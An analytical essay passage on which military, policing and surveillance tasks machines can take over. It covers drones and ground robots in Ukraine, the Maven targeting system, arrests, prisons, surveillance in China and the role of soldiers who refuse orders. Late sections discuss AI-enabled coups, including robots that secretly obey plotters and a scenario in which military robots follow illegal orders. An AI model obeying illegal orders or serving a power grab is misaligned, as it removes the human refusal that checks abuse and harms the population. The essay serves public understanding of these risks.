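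Teleoperation weakens Lee's point about distance in some cases. One operator could help a robot in Chile in the morning and another in Australia in the afternoon, if both robots were physically capable of the task. Teleoperation wouldn't help in a crawl space that no robot can get through.

### When the system holds the knowledge

Lee doubts that AI systems would have all the knowledge they needed. He argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the factories might take decades. Thousands of specialists know things nobody has written down, such as the settings that keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating those specialists' work is profitable. She adds that a more capable AI could work out the rest by reading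 and experimenting.

If Cotra is right, skilled manual workers could lose leverage while their jobs remain. The power-line crews in the earlier example had leverage of $1,800 million because replacing them took 30 weeks. If an AI system could talk a newcomer through the same repairs after three weeks of safety training, the crews' leverage would fall to $180 million. A strike would still cost as much each week, and robots would not have taken over any of the crews' work.

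Three weeks may be too short for jobs that need a licence, physical fitness or a practised hand. A worker can be told through an earpiece which joint to solder, but still needs a steady hand to do it. Workers can also withhold what they know, as the tailors in Delhi did by removing their cameras. This gets harder once enough of their colleagues have supplied recordings.

The directed workers would still have leverage as a group. An employer can replace one crew with untrained people, but if millions refuse together there may be nobody left to hire. Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with taking orders from an earpiece. The workers' bargaining power would depend less on scarce skills and more on organising in large numbers, while a system records what they say and do. In a sample report, Egolab warned the factory owner that workers from different stations had gathered near the wearer of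 camera 02 between 2:00 and 3:30 pm.

Monitoring on that scale did not prevent a strike at Pearl Global, the larger of the two factories. One worker said more than a thousand people gathered outside the gate and refused to start their shift, and they returned only when the company agreed to raise their pay in line with the new minimum wage.

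## Why can weapons be automated without dexterous robots?

Armed drones are the clearest exception to the predicted order of automation. They have no hands and many fly only once, yet by most accounts they now cause the majority of casualties in Russia's war against Ukraine. People still steer most of them, so they are closer to teleoperation than to automation. But the pilots' success shows that the drones are already physically capable enough, so removing the pilot mainly requires better software, while replacing a plumber would probably also require a better robotic hand.

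### Why destroying takes less skill than making

A flying machine avoids most of the obstacles that stop one on wheels or legs, such as mud, rubble and stairs. Engineers can also use simulators to train machines to fly, though simulators work poorly for teaching them to handle objects.

Weapons make only brief contact with their targets. An explosive has to arrive once and nothing needs to work afterwards, whereas an electrician joining two cables has to hold both, adjust to how they bend and leave a joint that will last for decades. The explosive can also be less precise. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukrainian forces expect self-steering drones to hit within a "reasonable radius" of a target, not at an exact point on it.

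An army can also use machines it expects to lose. A factory robot must work for thousands of hours to repay its price, so worn fingers and short-lived batteries are serious problems. A drone that flies once doesn't have to last or be repaired. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre, Molloy reports that Ukraine's forces used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025.

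Finally, an army can repeat a failed attempt. CSIS puts the success rate of drones that people steer all the way at about 10 to 20 per cent, rising to 70 or 80 per cent when software takes over the navigation. Xiaomi's humanoid succeeded at 98 per cent of its cycles and still needed somebody nearby. The difference is that every step of a production job has to work, while an attacker needs only one success. The chance of completing n steps in a row is again the success rate, p, to the power n. If attempts are independent of one another, an attacker's odds are much better:

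chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate each time | All of 10 steps succeed | At least one of 10 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | almost never | 80% |
| 75% | 6% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 82% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent, because radio jamming that defeats one drone will often defeat the next nine. The calculation also counts only the attacker's loss from a failure, which may be one cheap drone, and leaves out any bystanders a miss might kill. A factory owner loses money on every faulty part, but an army may lose nothing when it hits the wrong house, so it can deploy weapons at error rates that no factory would accept.

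### Which military jobs do machines do?

Striking is only one of the things an armed force does. The war in Ukraine supplies most of the evidence on the others.

| Function | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Drones carry the cameras, and software searches some of the footage | Fly the drones and check the findings |
| Choosing targets | Software recognises and tracks some objects | Confirm the target |
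| Deciding to strike | Very little | Give the order |
| Striking | Drones carry the explosive, and some steer themselves on the final approach | Launch them and steer most of the way |
| Supplying | Remote-controlled vehicles cover the last few kilometres | Load, drive and unload |
| Repairing | Very little | Nearly everything |
| Holding ground | Remote-controlled guns cover a few positions | Occupy and search trenches and buildings |

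In war, automation has gone furthest in tasks that resemble office work. CSIS reports that AI replaces 99 per cent of human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text, but it found no weapon on the Ukrainian battlefield that could pursue a goal by itself in a complex, unpredictable setting. Software might recognise a vehicle or steer a drone over the last stretch to its target, but it typically didn't find, select and attack a target without a person. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

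Those findings rest on evidence up to late 2024. Molloy, whose interviews and data run to mid-2026, describes a continuing move towards self-guided final approaches, which still work when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Jamming gives both armies a strong reason to automate steering, even if they want a person to make every decision to kill.

For decades, some weapons have been able to attack without an operator picking out each target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that waits over an area before striking. It searches for the signals of enemy radars and dives at one that is transmitting. A radar is easy to recognise because it broadcasts a distinctive signal. A soldier trying to surrender, or a farmer with a spade over one shoulder, is far harder for software to identify, and greater dexterity would not solve that problem.

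### Fixed guns in Korea and Israel

A gun bolted to a tower needs even less physical skill than a drone, since it only has to turn and fire. Around 2010, South Korea tested the SGR-A1, a sentry gun made by a Samsung company, near its border with North Korea. The gun could detect an approaching person with cameras and heat sensors and issue a spoken challenge. The manufacturer said a human operator had to approve any shot, although some reports described an automatic mode.

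The gun's task was unusually easy because nobody has permission to walk through the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. Detecting a human shape there is nearly enough to identify an intruder. Identifying a target in a market square would be much harder, though the gun's motors and barrel would be the same.

Israel put remote-controlled machine guns along its fence with Gaza in the late 2000s. Soldiers watch the camera feeds and fire the guns from a control room. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on some of the guns and on the communications towers that served the border defences. Its fighters then broke through the fence in many places. A fixed gun is easy to automate partly because it stays in one place, but that also lets an attacker study it for years. Human guards can move, improvise and pass on a warning when the network fails.

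### Maven and the office work of war

Before an air force can hit a building, somebody has to study images, compare reports, work out what the building is and match it with an available weapon. This is office work, which AI can speed up without handling physical objects. The American military does part of it with Maven, a system from the software company Palantir.

In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). If ten officers had divided the targets among themselves and spent all 24 hours approving strikes, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. Two officers would have had under three minutes per target. As the pace of strikes rises, a person can remain formally in charge of every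 decision but have less time to find a mistake.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. It is not yet clear whether software or people made the decisive error, but the case shows that automating the paperwork can raise the pace of killing while crews still fly the aircraft and launch the missiles.

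### How many casualties do drones cause?

Molloy reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view drones a year. A pilot steers each of these small aircraft through goggles that show its camera feed. Artillery has historically killed the most infantry, but Molloy says drones now cause about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties and supply 86 per cent of the targeting data that Ukrainian commanders receive.

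Ukraine's government goes further, saying that drones inflicted nearly all of Russia's more than 35,000 casualties in March 2026, according to Semafor. Semafor also notes that the evidence is biased, because drones record their own strikes while artillery casualties often go unseen. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose drones cause 600 of every 1,000 casualties and artillery causes the other 400, and cameras capture 95 per cent of the drone casualties but only 40 per cent of the artillery casualties. Analysts would then count 570 casualties from drones and 160 from artillery, and would put the drones' share at 78 per cent instead of 60.

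The two weapons also work together. When a drone finds a group of soldiers and a howitzer fires at them, both weapons contribute to the casualties, and a single percentage can't show that.

The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military, claimed that it struck 13,468 Russian soldiers in September 2026, 16,796 in October and 20,002 in November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian General Staff put all Russian losses that month, killed and wounded, at 68,104. If the two counts are comparable, the branch accounted for about 29 per cent of November's losses. Ordinary brigades fly drones too, so this figure is consistent with an estimate of 80 per cent for all drones but doesn't confirm it.

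Such precise totals are open to doubt. Ukraine's Defence Ministry said in September that its drone units had hit over 3,000 Russian ground robots since January, more than 500 of them in August (*More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones*, 2026). By late November the claim had passed 4,000. Yet *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) points out that the General Staff's count for the whole war since 2022 was 3,213. The total for one year can't exceed the total for the whole war, so the two offices must be counting different things, or at least one is wrong.

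The broad conclusion doesn't depend on the exact share. Both armies have reorganised around the threat from the air, no longer using ordinary trucks near the front and spreading out their infantry. They would have little reason to do so if drones were a minor danger that video footage made look larger.

### Robots on the supply run

Ground robots in this war are mostly small wheeled or tracked vehicles that an operator drives by remote control. Ukraine's Defence Ministry has published monthly totals of their missions. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* (UNITED24 Media) gives the figures to August, and *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) gives October's.

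| Month in 2026 | Missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| March | 9,072 |
| May | 14,059 |
| July | 19,940 |
| August | 25,143 |
| October | 31,398 |

Farrell explains that units earn points for each successful mission they log and can spend the points on equipment. Some of the fourfold rise may therefore come from units recording more of their trips, and perhaps splitting one trip into two. But Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, also reports an increase, with robots in the 3rd Assault Brigade delivering 30 tons of supplies in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later.

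Very little of this work is combat. The published totals cover supply and evacuation, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). In the 3rd Assault Brigade, those two jobs make up about 95 per cent of robot tasks and combat 2 per cent. If that brigade were typical, October's 31,398 supply and evacuation missions would imply roughly 660 combat missions, or about 21 a day along a front of 1,200 kilometres. The brigade has a battalion devoted to ground robots, so it may not be typical.

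These machines are suited to carrying supplies because moving a box takes no dexterity once somebody has loaded it. Commanders can also keep sending robots after losing several, which they could not do with human rescue teams. Bidochko describes a Ukrainian soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots on their way to him, but the seventh completed a 64-kilometre trip and brought him back alive.

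The trips are slow. In March 2026 a robot near Pokrovsk took 12 hours to fetch a casualty from 12 kilometres away, an average of two kilometres an hour. It survived a drone strike and a loss of communications on the way. An operator has to watch and steer for most of such a journey.

That may be starting to change. In November a Ukrainian regiment reported that a robot had covered nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission without human intervention. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* calls it the first reported mission of its kind. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand to build a three-dimensional map, and the robot followed a path they had set. The regiment says the system frees operators to look out for mines and drones, so it still needs operators even though they no longer steer. Handling a shell crater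 that appeared after the scan would be a harder test.

### Forty-five days with a machine gun

Holding ground is the task that people most often assume needs infantry. In December 2025 the Ukrainian unit NC13 said one of its robots had held a position for 45 days in a row, using machine-gun fire to stop every Russian attempt to get through. *Our terminator* (2025), by the Ukrainian military's news agency ArmyInform, reports that the operators worked from a secure shelter and that the unit lost nobody.

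The robot that reportedly held the position was one part of a system that included aircraft, pilots and mechanics. Drones kept constant watch overhead and relayed enemy movements to the robot's operator, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). In Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought*, the unit's commander says the robot was alone at the position but that his soldiers serviced it every two days, which works out to about 22 times over the mission. The accounts disagree on whether the mission took place in the summer of 2025 or that December, and all of them depend on the unit's own word.

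Even so, the unit's claim is plausible, because keeping an enemy out of an area requires far fewer abilities than occupying it. A gun that covers a crossroads from a distance can make the crossroads too dangerous to use. Occupying the area also involves tasks the gun can't do, such as searching a cellar, digging a new trench, bandaging a wounded civilian or noticing that different people are now living in the next house.

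Drones also let a few soldiers cover a long stretch of front. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in some sectors at most 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres, though Ukraine's shortage of troops is as much a cause as its technology. Such a line depends on clear weather. *As Fog Settled On The East, Russia Attacked Three Ways* (Axe, 2026) describes how fog covered part of Donetsk for nine hours on 13 November 2026, cutting Ukrainian drone flights by half, and Russian troops attacked under cover of it. The attacks had mixed results. Ukrainian forces spotted one armoured column nine miles out, so half the usual flights were sometimes enough to detect an attack.

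### The assault by 28 robots

Taking ground is harder than holding it. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. CSIS judges the attack a success but notes that people operated all the machines remotely.

A larger attempt in the autumn of 2026 failed. Russian channels reported in early November that Ukraine's Third Army Corps had sent 28 armed robots against positions near Lyman. Two carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried anti-tank weapons and eight carried explosives to detonate on arrival, according to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Both the number of robots and the claim that Russian forces stopped them come from the Russian side. Axe (2026) agrees in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero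 soldiers* that Russian drones won.

*Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026), from the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, treats the attack as a different kind of success because no Ukrainian infantry took part, so none died. It adds that hills and vegetation make ground robots harder to control by radio than aircraft.

The defeat supports the idea that flight is an advantage, because robots crawling over open ground were exposed to machines that could fly above every obstacle. But it is weaker evidence about the future than the word "failed" implies. Armies lose many infantry assaults too, and a commander can send another 28 robots more readily than another 28 soldiers.

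If the robots had reached the trench, they could have destroyed it or driven the defenders out, but people would still have had to go in to clear it. Reuters reports in *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, published in The Jerusalem Post, that ground robots struggle with physical obstacles and can't clear a trench or a building as an infantry team can.

In September, Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, launched a project called the Army of Robots, which aims to put a humanoid into combat within six months and take a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had already hailed the capture of a position by drones alone in the spring, so Fedorov may have a more demanding kind of capture in mind for the second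 goal. The first goal faces the same problems with hands, balance and battery life that keep humanoids in factory trials, and in combat the robots would also come under fire. A humanoid that only has to carry a bomb through a doorway would need far less skill than one that has to search the room.

### How many people are behind the machines?

Remote control moves people out of danger but doesn't necessarily reduce the number needed. The 45-day robot would have needed a gunner and a drone pilot on duty at all times. If each worked 60 hours a week, filling both posts would take between five and six people, not counting mechanics. Keeping three soldiers in a trench, with three more to relieve them, takes six. If each robot in the assault near Lyman had its own driver, the attack used 28 people, about as many as an infantry platoon.

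Ground robots save more labour on supply runs. One carries roughly 200 to 300 kilograms, as much as about ten soldiers with 25-kilogram packs. According to Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, one unit's robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or just under five hours a trip. At that rate, October's missions would have taken about 154,000 hours of driving, which about 580 drivers could have covered working 60 hours a week. The real number of drivers must be much higher, because they also wait, train and prepare, and units can't share them freely. A pickup truck carries more and needs one driver for a shorter trip, so replacing it with a robot protects the driver but saves no labour.

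Commanders expect robots to replace more people. Andrii Biletskyi, who leads the Third Army Corps, says infantry now does only a tenth of the tasks it did before the threat from the air became constant, and the corps wants robots to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026. Mykola Zinkevych, the commander of NC13, says robots replaced about 6,000 infantrymen in a single operation that autumn. Both officers serve in a corps known for its robots, and their figures don't show how many people moved from the trenches to a control room or a workshop.

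Partial autonomy can reduce the number of people an army needs even where a human chooses every target. CSIS reports that self-steering drones often need one or two flights to hit a target, where pilots had needed eight or nine, so each hit takes at least three quarters less flying. Training also gets shorter, taking between 30 minutes and a day, so an army can more quickly replace a pilot who refuses to fly.

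A hundred armed robots would need 16 operators under the earlier rule of thumb if each robot needed help a tenth of the time. More might be needed in a battle, because most of the robots could need help at once, as many of Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut. A commander who didn't want to wait for enough operators could let the robots act without them, which is a decision more about acceptable risk than about engineering.

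The operators also rely on people to load, repair and build the machines, and that work does require dexterity. Expendable drones seldom need repair, but they have to be replaced constantly. If each of the 4.5 million drones built in 2025 took an assumed three hours to assemble by hand, the work would have occupied 6,750 people full-time. That excludes the people who made the motors and batteries. An army that automated all its shooting would still depend on this workforce, though it could stockpile drones in advance or buy them from abroad.

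The claim that armed force will be automated last is therefore wrong about destruction. Weapons already work at the front, even though general-purpose robots can't yet handle the work in a kitchen. The remaining obstacles to removing the operator are recognition, communications and getting a government to let software kill. The claim holds up better for clearing buildings, occupying ground, and the policing and detention that would follow. Those tasks require keeping people alive, so a ruler could have machines that can destroy a district years before having any that can search it.

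## Can a government control a population with machines alone?

In July 2016, police in Dallas cornered a gunman who had killed five officers. After hours of failed negotiation, they killed him by setting off explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. The robot couldn't have taken his rifle, handcuffed him and brought him out alive.

Destructive coercion ends when the target is dead or destroyed, or when the threat frightens someone into obeying. Custodial coercion has to keep a person alive and under control, sometimes for years and often while they resist. Governments rely on custody because a prisoner can answer questions, stand trial and later return to work.

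The threat of destruction enforces some orders better than others. An armed drone can enforce an order not to cross a bridge, because anyone who crosses is easy to see. An order to repair the bridge is harder to enforce, because somebody has to know who can do the work and whether they are doing it badly on purpose.

### An arrest, step by step

| Step | What it needs | What machines can do |
|---|---|---|
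| Identify a suspect | Judgement | Match faces, phones and number plates, with some errors |
| Authorise the arrest | Judgement | Prepare the paperwork |
| Find the suspect | Little dexterity | Search camera footage and phone records, or follow from the air |
| Enter the building | Hands | Blow a door open, but not search every room |
| Pick out the right person | Judgement | Compare faces, if people show them |
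| Handcuff the suspect | Hands and restraint | Almost nothing |
| Search clothes and bags | Hands and touch | Scan for metal |
| Drive to a police station | Restraint | Drive, but not get a struggling person into the car |
| Question and charge | Judgement | Much of the office work |
| Hold in prison | All three | Lock doors and watch corridors |

Cognitive automation helps police most before they arrive to make an arrest and after the suspect is in a cell. The steps in between are harder to automate than most factory work because the suspect may resist. A robot would have to overpower an adult without breaking a wrist or stopping the person's breathing.

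South Korea's attempts to arrest its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, show how much an arrest depends on the steps between finding a person and detaining him. Investigators knew where Yoon was on 3 January 2025, but his guards blocked their way and they left after more than five hours. Twelve days later the authorities returned with about 3,000 police officers, ladders and wire cutters, and most of the guards stood aside.

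Prisons should be easier to automate, because designers can fit the building to the task, as engineers do in factories. Locked doors and fixed routes already let a few guards control many people. Even so, England and Wales had roughly 23,000 front-line prison officers for about 87,000 prisoners in 2025, or one for every four. If each officer works 40 hours a week, about one is on duty for every 16 prisoners on average, before allowing for leave and sickness.

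Prisons are hard to run without officers. When prison officers across New York State walked out in February 2025, the locks and cameras still worked, but the governor had to send in thousands of National Guard troops. The strike lasted about three weeks, and the state dismissed some 2,000 officers who would not return.

### Crowds and towns

Machines can disperse a crowd more easily than they can physically remove it. In 2018 Israel used drones to drop tear gas on Palestinian protesters near the Gaza fence. Tear gas may clear a square for an afternoon, but it won't remove people who have chained themselves together or stop protesters from returning the next morning.

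In February 2022, truck drivers protesting against Canada's pandemic rules blocked the centre of Ottawa for three weeks. Towing companies were unwilling to move the trucks, so the government used emergency powers to make them help. Police officers then cleared the streets on foot and arrested nearly 200 people.

An occupying force has to search houses, check travellers, guard the water supply and settle disputes every day and in every district. Drones can watch the streets between those tasks, which reduces the need for patrols, but they can't find a rifle hidden under a floor.

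### How many people does it take?

Estimates of the size of such a force usually start from *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995), which compares the number of police and soldiers with the population they controlled.

| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policing in the United States | 2.3 |
| American zone of Germany after the Second World War | 2.2 |
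| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | 5.7 |
| Malaya, 1952 | About 20 |
| Northern Ireland | About 20 |

Quinlivan argues that population size matters more than the number of rebels, because the security forces have to protect and watch everybody. The German figure is low because the war had ended and the force had limited aims, such as keeping order and suppressing the black market. In Northern Ireland, Britain kept about 32,000 security personnel among 1.6 million people for more than 25 years.

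Quinlivan offered these cases as a guide to scale, but 20 per 1,000 later became a popular rule. McGrath argues in *Troop Density* that the rule rests on questionable assumptions. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) describes a US Army analysis of 42 insurgencies that put the minimum at only 2.8 soldiers per 1,000 residents, with more needed as violence rises.

The number of troops needed also depends on their purpose. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that protecting and coercing a population takes denser forces than fighting the enemy directly. It also finds that armies fighting insurgents abroad needed fewer troops when they tried to win people over than when they coerced them. A ruler whom most people accept may therefore manage with ordinary police numbers, while 20 per 1,000 is a reasonable figure for a population that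 resists.

In a hostile city of a million people, that ratio means 20,000 security personnel. If each works 60 hours a week, about 7,100 are on duty at once, or one for every 140 residents. Quinlivan calculated that holding such a city at just over half this density could tie up a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions.

The split below is invented, but it shows what machines could change.

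| Job | People without machines | People with machines |
|---|---|---|
| Watching and patrolling | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Intelligence and paperwork | 3,000 | 500 |
| Driving, supply and repair | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Searching, arresting and guarding | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 9,000 |

Machines replace more than half the force, but the city still needs nearly four times as many people as ordinary American policing does. Two thirds of the remaining staff do custodial work, up from 30 per cent. If they refused to work, the government could still see everything that happened in the city but would have few ways to respond without violence.

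### Punishing people without arresting them

A government can avoid many arrests by using penalties that need no physical contact. Software can issue a fine, freeze a bank account or cancel a train ticket. These penalties work because people depend on networks that somebody else can cut them off from, and the penalties become more powerful as cash and paper tickets disappear.

In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used the pandemic health app in this way against customers of several rural banks who had lost access to their savings and planned to protest. They turned the health codes of 1,317 customers red, which barred those customers from public transport and many buildings. After a public outcry, the city punished five officials. In July more than a thousand people protested, and men in plain clothes dragged and beat them. The app had obstructed the protesters for a few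 weeks, but breaking up the protest still required people.

The Canadian government also combined the two methods. Banks froze more than 200 accounts linked to the protests, which probably encouraged some drivers to leave, but the police still had to remove the rest.

Electronic tags come closer to custody because they can confine someone at home without a guard, but a person has to fit them. In September 2024 the contractor Serco fell behind on fitting tags in England and Wales, and some prisoners released early went home without one. If a wearer cuts the strap, the tag can send an alarm, but an officer has to go and find the wearer.

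Each of these penalties depends partly on a harsher one. Someone who ignores a fine may lose access to a bank account, and someone who then lives on cash and borrowed phones may eventually face arrest. A government without enough officers would have to replace arrest with lethal force. Few people would believe a threat to kill over an unpaid fine unless the government had already carried it out. But if the government killed people for minor offences, offenders would have less reason to avoid serious ones. Someone who had already broken a curfew, for example, would face no greater penalty for blowing up a power station.

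### The people behind China's cameras

China has probably gone furthest in combining surveillance with everyday control, but its system still uses a great deal of labour. Minxin Pei, a political scientist who used local yearbooks to piece together how the system works, calls labour and organisation its backbone in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024). China has about 2 million uniformed police, or 1.4 per 1,000 people, a lower rate than the United States had in Quinlivan's comparison. But Pei estimates that another 7 to 11 people per 1,000 act as general informants, mostly without pay. That comes to between 9.8 and 15.4 million people, not counting the more specialised informants whom the police recruit.

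These helpers let China keep its secret police small. According to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), East Germany's Stasi employed 91,000 full-time officers, or 0.6 per cent of the population. The same share of China's population would be 8.4 million, but the country's main domestic security agency probably has about 100,000 agents.

Electronic surveillance has gaps that people have to fill. A target can wear a mask or leave a phone at home, so local officials and informants have to check where many targets are. Around politically sensitive dates, the authorities may assign five people to watch one important target.

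Only a few people can be watched this closely at a time. Pei estimates that slightly under 1 per cent of the population is on the two main watch lists. In a city of a million, that would be nearly 10,000 people. Giving each a five-person team would take nearly 50,000 watchers, more than twice the force needed at 20 per 1,000. Pei thinks the system could be overwhelmed if economic stagnation drove another 1 per cent of the population into protest or other hostile activity.

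Neighbourhood administration needs many workers too. Chinese cities are divided into small grids, whose workers record who lives where and keep in touch with landlords and shopkeepers. Table.Media's *Gridworker* (2025) puts the cost at billions a year. CASSIS's *Exploring Shenzhen's state gig economy* (2026) finds that even in Shenzhen, a showcase for "smart" government, a digital platform sends tasks to workers on insecure contracts and measures their performance. This system resembles AI-directed human labour more than automation.

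AI could still replace many of the people who carry out surveillance, since reading messages and linking names to addresses is office work. Software may already do more of this than the evidence suggests. Pei acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part of surveillance works, because the details are secret. Software that monitored every phone's microphone would make some informants unnecessary, but it would miss a conversation between neighbours who had left their phones indoors.

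Police robots have taken over much less. New York's police tried a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023, but an officer accompanied it, and the trial ended within months. PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* reports that humanoids are beginning to direct traffic in China. Directing traffic needs arm signals and a view of the road, so it shows little about whether a robot can make an arrest. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, says that using robots to close gaps in surveillance and replace a shrinking workforce would fit Beijing's plans.

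### Would the threat of killing be enough?

Seizing power takes far fewer people than governing. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson explains why a minority of the armed forces can sometimes carry out a successful coup. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, he argues that most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince each unit that the others have already accepted the coup. They may capture a radio station and announce victory, expecting soldiers to believe them if nobody contradicts the announcement.

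A tenth of the army could win in this way even if most of the rest privately opposed it. Davidson thinks the same could happen with military robots. If 10 per cent secretly obeyed the plotters and the other 90 per cent were programmed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10 per cent might be enough. Plotters could therefore use destructive machines to take power before custodial machines exist.

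The new ruler would then have to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society had stopped cooperating. Shooting port workers who stay at home doesn't reopen the port, though fear of being shot may make some of them return to work.

Terror can keep a population quiet for a long time. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, and by 1980 its army's campaign had killed nearly a third of the population and destroyed most of the armed resistance, according to Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works*. The first major public protest came only in 1988.

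But the killing also created opposition that later helped to end Indonesian rule. In November 1991 soldiers fired on a peaceful funeral procession in the capital, Dili, and killed more than 200 people. A British film-maker's footage of the shooting caused outrage abroad. When the East Timorese voted in 1999, almost 80 per cent chose independence. So an army can kill on an enormous scale and still fail to make the survivors accept its rule. Terror may not always defeat itself, though, since it took the fall of Indonesia's dictator, an economic crisis and heavy foreign pressure to bring about the vote.

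Killing also destroys information, because a captured organiser might have revealed where the others meet. Neighbours frightened by the killing may stop talking to officials, or denounce innocent people to protect themselves. Better surveillance would reduce this loss, because a government that can read everyone's messages has less need to question prisoners.

Fear is least useful for forcing people to do skilled work. In the Congo Free State, the private colony of Belgium's King Leopold II, armed men forced villagers to gather rubber around the turn of the twentieth century. They could weigh each basket, so they knew who had missed a quota. It would have been harder to judge whether a frightened engineer was working carefully. Even this crude system used custody as well as killing. Soldiers held women hostage until their husbands returned with rubber.

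### When soldiers refuse

Human security forces can also refuse to carry out the terror. Chenoweth (2025) recounts in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* that police in Serbia in 2000 were ordered to fire on unarmed demonstrators and pretended not to hear. Activists listening on stolen police radios heard the order, saw that nobody was obeying and realised they had won.

Orders to detain or remove people can fail in the same way. During South Korea's brief martial law in December 2024, the commander of the army's special forces did not carry out an order that, he later testified, was to drag lawmakers out of parliament. The lawmakers voted to end martial law within hours. The Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization* counts South Korea, Guatemala and Bangladesh among recent successes for democratic movements, but says movements have struggled in Hong Kong, Georgia and Venezuela.

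Stephan and Chenoweth measured how often such refusals accompanied success in 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. They counted only large-scale breakdowns in obedience as defection, not individual desertions. Defection had no significant effect on the outcome of violent campaigns, but the paper reports that it made nonviolent ones 46 times more likely to succeed.

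That figure compares odds, so it doesn't mean the chance of success was 46 times as high. Suppose that, without defections, one campaign succeeds for every four that fail, a success rate of 20 per cent. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives 46 successes for every four failures, or 92 per cent. The difference is still very large, but the estimate is based on 94 nonviolent campaigns, and the data don't record whether the defections or the success came first. Soldiers may change sides because a government is already losing.

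Stephan and Chenoweth also found that security forces defected in about 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without large-scale defections. Other groups, such as officials and business leaders, can also withdraw their support, and strikes can make a country too hard to run.

Rulers already try to stop soldiers from defecting. Chenoweth describes governments that teach recruits to see protesters as foreign agents, buy off senior figures, divide the security forces into rival branches and purge anyone they suspect. AI has so far mattered more in surveillance, propaganda and selective repression than in keeping soldiers loyal, and Chenoweth doesn't list it among the main ways of securing their loyalty.

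Armed drones would change this by reducing the number of people who have to agree to shoot. Any of the 500 officers in a police line might disobey, and some may have relatives in the crowd. If ten operators can direct enough drones to replace that line, a ruler needs only ten willing people, and they can work far from the crowd. With fully autonomous weapons, the decision to shoot would move to whoever writes and controls the software. In one of Forethought's scenarios, designers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and the robots sometimes follow illegal orders. Designers could instead make machines refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the restraint that soldiers now provide.

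A government that replaced the people who shoot with machines would still need people, at first, to arrest, search and guard. It might be able to massacre a crowd without its police but still need them to detain the organisers quietly. Killing unarmed people in public is the kind of repression most likely to backfire, and Chenoweth notes that rulers now prefer to jail selected opponents and avoid public brutality.

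### When the ruler no longer needs workers

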